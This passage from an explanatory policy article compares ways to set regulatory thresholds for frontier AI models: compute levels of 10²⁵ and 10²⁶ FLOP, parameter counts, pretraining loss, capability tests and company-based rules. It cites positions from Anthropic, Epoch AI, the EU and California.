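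The disclosure also worries people who want international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. On LessWrong, backslashN argued that small, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute it takes to produce the dangerous abilities. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

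### Lowering the line to 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large AI developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If competitors' models are already above 10²⁶ FLOP, lowering the threshold would mainly add Claude models to those covered.

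Anthropic's draft federal bill also sets its threshold at 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups.

Sacks has a point about thresholds based only on compute. At the H100 rental price used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The number of models above any fixed threshold also keeps rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A revenue test like California's would address much of this objection by exempting small companies, but it would also exempt those with dangerous models.

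Epoch AI concludes that as more models exceed the threshold, regulators will have to either handle a large number of them or raise the threshold over time. Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. They would have to raise it as companies spend more on training if they want to cover only the few most advanced models, but lower it as better algorithms make training more efficient if they want to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability.

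The European Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, but it also expects the standard for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. California legislators removed a power to adjust part of the state's law by regulation. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and send its recommendations to the legislature.

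Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, for example one set at a tenth of that run's compute. They forecast that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. If Grok 4 is the largest run, Epoch AI's estimate of its compute would currently put the threshold at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would exclude DeepSeek V4-Pro and might exclude some of the record-setting Claude models, so it would limit the number of models covered without solving the problem McCandlish describes.

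### Lines that don't use compute

A limit on **total parameters** would be easy to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters in the files. The developer also knows the number before training starts. California's reviewers have to consider, among other things, whether a threshold can be determined early and verified by outsiders. But total parameters would be a poor guide to which models need attention. The table shows the effect of a limit of 1 trillion.

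| Model | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 1 trillion parameters? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6-10T | 10 trillion | At most 5.5 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | Under 5 × 10²¹ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4, as leaked | 1.8 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |

The threshold would cover two lightly trained research models from 2021 and exclude a dense model that took hundreds of times as much compute as either. It also wouldn't fix the problem with DeepSeek-V3, which falls below it with 671 billion parameters. A developer could also stay below the threshold by making a model smaller and training it for longer.

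Lawyers would also have to define what counts as a parameter. Under a threshold of 700 billion parameters, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would be exempt at its published count of 552 billion, but covered if its lookup tables were included, for a total of 748 billion. If the law didn't count such tables, developers could avoid it by moving a model's knowledge out of its experts and into the tables.

A threshold based on active parameters would avoid covering a model merely because it stores many experts. However, it would not account for the amount of training, and it would give developers a reason to make their models sparser. It would also need a rule for models like V4.1-Flash, whose active parameter count differs between processing input and generating output.

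**Pretraining loss** would treat sparse and dense models more evenly, since it measures how well they predict, not how large they are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss the gains from reasoning training, which a compute total understates.

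Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are meant to address. They apply equally to sparse and dense models, and they can reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, distillation and tools. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, so tests can't replace compute for advance notice. The results also depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. Tests therefore work better as the second stage that Heim and Koessler describe.

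Rules that apply to companies avoid most disputes about a model's size. Epoch AI suggests that regulating organisations or particular uses of AI could complement compute thresholds. California already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works in practice.

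In November 2026, California's government recommended going further, with baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If such standards covered every model a company makes, the rules would apply to an incident even if the model involved had too few active parameters or training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.
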